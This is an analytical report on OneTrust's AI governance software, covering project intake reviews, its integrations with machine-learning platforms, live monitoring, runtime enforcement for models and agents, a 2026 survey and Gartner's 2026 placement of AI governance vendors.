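The main criticism of this approach, which also applied to the 2023 risk levels, is that a questionnaire records only what staff know and say. The head of personnel could truthfully answer that the hiring model uses no data on applicants' sex, even if it has learned to penalise career breaks and ranks women lower as a result. TrustArc calls its template a self-assessment that "provides no guarantee". OneTrust's October 2025 slides similarly criticise compliance tools used alone as disconnected from how AI behaves. In March 2026, OneTrust announced live monitoring and contrasted it with "point-in-time compliance" (OneTrust, 2026).

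At intake there is often no system to observe yet, and the plan is easiest to change then. DBTA's *How to build an AI project intake workflow*, a summary of a OneTrust e-book, presents early review as a way to avoid investing in high-stakes projects that do not fit a company's goals. In the example of a lender's hiring model, the head of personnel already knows the model's purpose, its training data and who will make the final decision. From those facts alone, a reviewer could question whether the lender should copy its past decisions at all. The reviewer could limit the model to checking for required qualifications, or reject the project before the engineers have spent a month on it.

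This is a good answer for faults in the plan, but not for the penalty for career breaks, which appears only after the engineers have trained the model. Finding that penalty takes a test that compares the rankings of men and women, and a questionnaire can at least make people run one. TrustArc's template has questions about accuracy metrics and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail), and it prompts respondents to describe some of their safeguards or attach documents. Reviewers learn much more if they insist on seeing the results instead of accepting a "yes".

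The best evidence for early review would be the number of projects it has stopped or changed, but the customer accounts OneTrust has published describe other benefits. In a testimonial on OneTrust's *Govern AI Risk*, Blackbaud, which makes software for charities and other non-profits, credits the product with having "accelerated our approvals" and helped to build oversight into each phase of its AI work. According to OneTrust's March 2026 release, the logistics company Kuehne + Nagel uses the product to collect proposals from employees and classify them under the AI Act. Both accounts suggest that large companies use the intake process, but neither includes the number of projects stopped or changed, and a vendor would naturally quote satisfied customers.

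Early review also depends on an accurate first description. If the head of personnel called her project "a search tool for CVs", the lender's rule for recruitment might not apply. The project could then go onto the fast track, where the software might approve it before anyone read the form. A lender that allows automatic approval should have someone regularly read a sample of the approved forms.

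## Connections to machine-learning platforms and the move to live monitoring

A connection to a machine-learning platform lets OneTrust collect information without relying on anyone to fill in a form. Suppose the lender's engineers build the hiring model in Amazon SageMaker, a platform for training and deploying models. When they save a version in SageMaker's model registry, OneTrust can copy the details into the inventory, even if the head of personnel called her project "a search tool for CVs".

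OneTrust also uses its connections to monitor AI systems in use and enforce rules on them. Its marketing tends not to distinguish these functions clearly, but OneTrust separates them in a set of slides on how governance programmes mature. A company first catalogues its AI and assesses the risks, then monitors it across platforms, and finally enforces controls automatically. The distinction matters to a buyer because OneTrust may import records from a platform without monitoring or controlling the models there.

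### From a model registry to the inventory

OneTrust describes much the same sequence for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI. At the lender it would go roughly like this:

1. The lender gives OneTrust access to its account on the platform.
2. An engineer registers a model or an agent there, and OneTrust detects it.
3. OneTrust creates a record in the inventory, or updates the existing one.
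4. Someone links the record to a project and to its training data.
5. The software starts an impact assessment if the lender's rules call for one.

According to SecurityInfoWatch's *OneTrust expands Azure OpenAI integration for smarter AI agent governance*, the Azure version registers models and agents as soon as engineers create them. In the fourth step, customers can associate models, agents and training data with projects, but the article does not specify whether the software ever makes those links itself.

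IBM describes its own connection to SageMaker more explicitly. A business user describes the proposed use and completes the risk assessment, and a developer then writes a model card in SageMaker. IBM's software checks once a minute for new, changed or deleted cards and copies the changes across. The business user then links the model to its use. A person probably has to make this link in OneTrust too, because a registry would not normally show which projects use a model.

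OneTrust's announcements do not list the fields that transfer. A registry typically holds a model's name, version, creator and date, and sometimes test scores, so these fields are the most likely to transfer. *AI Governance Starts With Context, Not Just Infrastructure* (Evans, 2025), a OneTrust blog post about Vertex AI, lists what engineers' tools usually lack: the purpose of a system, whether people consented to this use of their data, and which laws and internal policies apply. The argument helps to sell OneTrust's product, but it is right about registries. The entry for the hiring model could look the same whether the lender used it to pick applicants for interview or to predict how many would turn up. Someone still has to add the purpose, the legal justification and the arrangements for human oversight.

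The connection also depends on engineers using the registry. OneTrust promises that "any model registered in Databricks Unity Catalog" will appear in its inventory, but the connection would not add a model that an engineer trains on a laptop and never registers.

### Which platforms, and since when

In May 2023, OneTrust promised connections to model registries and MLOps tools in general. By November, it had named four in *Preparing organizations for the next trust frontier* (2023): Google Vertex, SageMaker, Azure Machine Learning and MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking and storing models. In February 2024, OneTrust announced the SageMaker, Azure Machine Learning and Vertex connections as new. SageMaker support probably began between November and February. February is the safer estimate, because OneTrust is unlikely to have called the connections new if customers had been using them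 for months.

Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning is for companies that train their own models, Azure OpenAI gives them access to OpenAI's models, and Foundry is for building applications and agents. The lender might use Azure Machine Learning for its loan model and the other two for its chatbot. OneTrust announced the Azure OpenAI connection on 28 February 2025, according to Metro Atlanta CEO's *OneTrust Expands Azure OpenAI Integration for Smarter AI Agent Governance* (2025). OneTrust (2026) still listed "Azure ML Studio" separately from Foundry in June 2026, so the new connection did not replace the older one for Azure Machine Learning.

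OneTrust connected in stages to Databricks, which sells a platform for storing and analysing data and building AI. Databricks' Unity Catalog tracks data and models and controls who may use them. OneTrust released a preview of data policy enforcement there in June 2025. *OneTrust Research & Product Updates Show Need for AI Governance* (Smith, 2025) reported that OneTrust added continuous synchronisation of AI projects in September and that this feature was already generally available. On 28 October, OneTrust (2025) announced that it had become a validated Databricks technology partner. The announcement describes what the connection offers but not what Databricks checked before validating it.

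The table combines these dates with the functions that OneTrust lists on its current product page, *Ship AI Faster With Risk Control Where AI Runs*. A dash means the page does not name the platform for that function.

| Platform | Import of records | Evaluation scores | Search of logs for personal data | Ready-made policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon SageMaker | Between November 2023 and February 2024 | – | – | – |
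| Azure Machine Learning | Between November 2023 and February 2024 | – | – | – |
| Google Vertex AI and Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Vertex between November 2023 and February 2024 | Yes | – | – |
| Azure OpenAI and Foundry | Azure OpenAI in February 2025 | Yes, for Foundry | Yes, for Foundry | – |
| Databricks | MLflow by November 2023, Unity Catalog in September 2025 | Yes | – | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock, a service for using ready-made models | By March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

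The newer functions are mostly available on generative AI and agent platforms. If the lender trained its loan and hiring models in SageMaker, it could import their records, but the page does not list live monitoring for either model. Its chatbot, built on Bedrock, would get all four functions. This fits awkwardly with the AI Act, under which credit scoring and recruitment are high-risk and an ordinary chatbot faces much lighter requirements.

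OneTrust's June 2026 release describes broader coverage, with enforcement across development, deployment and runtime. It lists seven integrations, including SageMaker and Azure ML Studio, but doesn't specify which functions each one supports. The product page omits SageMaker and Azure ML Studio from its list of platforms supported "out of the box". They may just need more setup, but a company that relies on either should ask for a demonstration of the function it wants.

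Companies can also build their own connection with OneTrust's documented developer API. The lender's engineers could write a script that creates and links a record whenever they register a model.

### Monitoring models in use

OneTrust announced live monitoring in March 2026, almost three years after first promising alerts for drift and bias. Much of the measuring seems to happen on the connected platforms. *AI Governance Demonstration* (Wiseman, 2026), a set of OneTrust slides from June, describes support for the platforms' existing evaluation tools, with scores for toxicity, bias and helpfulness. Some of these scores come from a language model acting as a judge, which grades another model's answers. Wiseman marked OneTrust's own "compliance evaluators", which would test for safety and bias, as "Next", so the company had presumably not released them.

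The lender could use a judge of this kind to detect rude or useless answers from its chatbot. The judge is much less suited to the loan model because it normally grades one answer at a time, and unequal approval rates only become visible when someone compares thousands of decisions by group.

OneTrust's marketing mentions drift again, possibly with a different meaning. In June 2026 the company listed it among the signals that customers could observe, alongside hallucinations (false model outputs presented as fact) and anomalous behaviour. The product page refers to "drift or out-of-scope activity after approval", which suggests a system acting outside its approved purpose, such as a chatbot that starts giving investment advice. OneTrust does not explain on the page how it would detect drift in the older sense of a decline in a model's performance.

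OneTrust searches the logs of prompts and responses from Bedrock and Foundry for personal data and reports any it finds. If customers keep pasting their bank details into the lender's chatbot, the privacy office can find out without waiting for a complaint. Because the logs record past exchanges, the search can limit a leak but not prevent it.

On 18 November 2026 OneTrust announced dashboards that bring several of these measurements together for each model and agent. According to IT Business Net, they show usage, associated risks, evaluation coverage, personal data found in outgoing text, and the number of input and output tokens. Providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that a language model processes, so the token count is mainly useful for controlling costs. "Evaluation coverage" presumably means how much of a company's AI has been evaluated. A company could reach full coverage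 with models that scored badly, so a reviewer would also need to see the results.

### Enforcing rules at runtime

Runtime enforcement means applying a policy while a system is running. OneTrust's product page uses "enforcement action" loosely, to cover both automatic safeguards and messages recommending what the system's owner should do. Only the safeguards stop anything, so a high count of enforcement actions could consist mostly of messages.

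The earliest AI-related controls acted on data. In the June 2025 Databricks preview, OneTrust (2025) described two methods. Row filtering hides the records of people who have not consented to a particular use, and column masking hides sensitive details according to a user's role and declared purpose. OneTrust supplies the policy and Unity Catalog enforces it. By autumn, according to its release page *Redefining Governance for the Age of AI* (2025), OneTrust offered the same controls for Snowflake, another data platform.

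OneTrust's example is a model that requests credit histories and receives them without race or gender. A lender would want this for its loan model, although details such as a postcode could still reveal much of what the mask hides. Masking can also hinder testing, because comparing approval rates for men and women requires knowing each applicant's gender. Because the masks depend on role and purpose, the lender could let a small testing team see the hidden columns.

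In March 2026 OneTrust extended enforcement from data to models and agents. Its software checks a connected platform's guardrails (filters and limits on what a system may take in or produce) and can apply protections such as blocking personal data. The platforms have their own guardrails, such as Google's Model Armor, which protects systems on Vertex AI, and Evans calls such controls essential. OneTrust adds a central place to set the policy and see which systems lack protection. A company that uses only one platform may therefore gain much less from OneTrust than a company that uses four.

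OneTrust also sells AI Guard, a set of Python tools that engineers build into their applications. It scans prompts for sensitive data and can remove that data before it reaches the model. This comes closer to preventing a leak than searching the logs afterwards, but it works only in applications where engineers have added AI Guard.

Agents need different controls because they act as well as write. On 29 September 2026, OneTrust introduced CORIE (Contextual Orchestration for Reasoning, Intelligence, and Evidence). According to IT Business Net's *OneTrust CORIE™ Governs AI Agents at Machine Speed* (2026), it applies a company's rules at the tool call, when an agent requests an action from other software. CORIE can allow the action, stop it or send it to a person, and it records the request and the policy behind the decision. In OneTrust's example, a marketing agent requests data it is not allowed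 to use, and CORIE blocks the request before any of the data reaches the model.

This could help with dangers that privacy questionnaires miss, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. The company would need a rule that separates the right files from the wrong ones, or one that has a person review every deletion, which would be safer but slow. The announcement contains no customer results and no figures on how often CORIE blocks harmless actions or lets harmful ones through.

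### The 2026 survey

OneTrust supported the launch with its *2026 AI-Ready Governance Report*, in which 87% of respondents said their organisations encourage the use of agents and 47% said they have clear governance, oversight and controls. If both figures cover the same people, between 40% and 53% of respondents work for organisations that encourage agents without clear governance. The share is 40% if every organisation with clear governance also encourages agents, and 53% if every organisation without it does.

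Neither the announcement nor the product page gives the number of respondents, the way OneTrust chose them or the wording of the questions. The previous year's survey covered 1,250 governance executives in North America and Europe, according to Smith, but the 2026 sample may have been different. OneTrust also sells software to address the gap it reports. The finding is plausible, since companies often adopt a technology before setting rules for it, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

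### Rivals and the Gartner placement

Collibra, whose main business is cataloguing companies' data, also imports records from machine-learning platforms, so this feature does not set OneTrust apart. Collibra's *About the AWS SageMaker AI integration via Edge* describes copying the details of SageMaker models into Collibra's catalogue, and the company has a similar connection for Azure Machine Learning. Its full list includes essentially the same seven integrations as OneTrust's June 2026 release, plus SAP AI Core.

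Collibra may have a closer connection to Amazon than OneTrust does for syncing metadata. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Unified Studio adds metadata sync with third-party catalogs* (2026) announced that SageMaker's catalogue would link with Atlan, Alation and Collibra. The Collibra link works in both directions. OneTrust is not included, although its own SageMaker connection concerns models, while Amazon's announcement covers data and AI assets more generally.

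ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to manage their IT, has a similar inventory to OneTrust's. ServiceNow's *AI Assets Inventory API*, updated in June 2026, covers AI systems, models, datasets and prompts (the instructions given to a model). OneTrust's newer API has no separate record type for prompts. ServiceNow also gives every new record the risk class "To be determined" until someone changes it, which is sensible because it keeps unassessed models from being mistaken for low-risk ones. The two companies are rivals but also partners, since OneTrust connects its approval workflows to ServiceNow.

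OneTrust's advantage more likely comes from its older business. A company that already keeps its consent records and privacy assessments in OneTrust can use them to decide which data a model may access. ServiceNow has a similar advantage with IT departments, because its AI records can link to the business applications it already tracks.

In June 2026 the research firm Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms. A Magic Quadrant is a chart that places vendors by "completeness of vision" and "ability to execute". Holistic AI, one of the companies on it, puts the number of vendors at 13. OneTrust's description of the chart gives these positions:

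| Group | Vision | Execution | Vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Higher | Higher | IBM, ServiceNow, Truyo |
| Challengers | Lower | Higher | Holistic AI |
| Visionaries | Higher | Lower | OneTrust, Airia, ModelOp, Credo AI, Monitaur |
| Niche Players | Lower | Lower | SAP, Reliance AI, Cranium AI, Saidot |

The label "Visionary" is less favorable than it sounds, because Gartner rated OneTrust's understanding of the market and its plans more highly than its ability to deliver on them. OneTrust was in the upper part of its group, fairly near the Leaders. Collibra is not on the chart, perhaps only because it did not meet Gartner's conditions for inclusion.

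In *OneTrust Debuts as a Visionary in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™*, Iyer (2026), who is in charge of AI products at OneTrust, writes that Gartner highlighted the central inventory and the workflows that run from intake through approval to runtime enforcement, but mentions no criticism. Gartner's report probably contains some, because Holistic AI advertises the "strengths and cautions" that Gartner identified for it. Buyers would benefit from reading the cautions about OneTrust in the full report, especially any that explain the lower score for execution.
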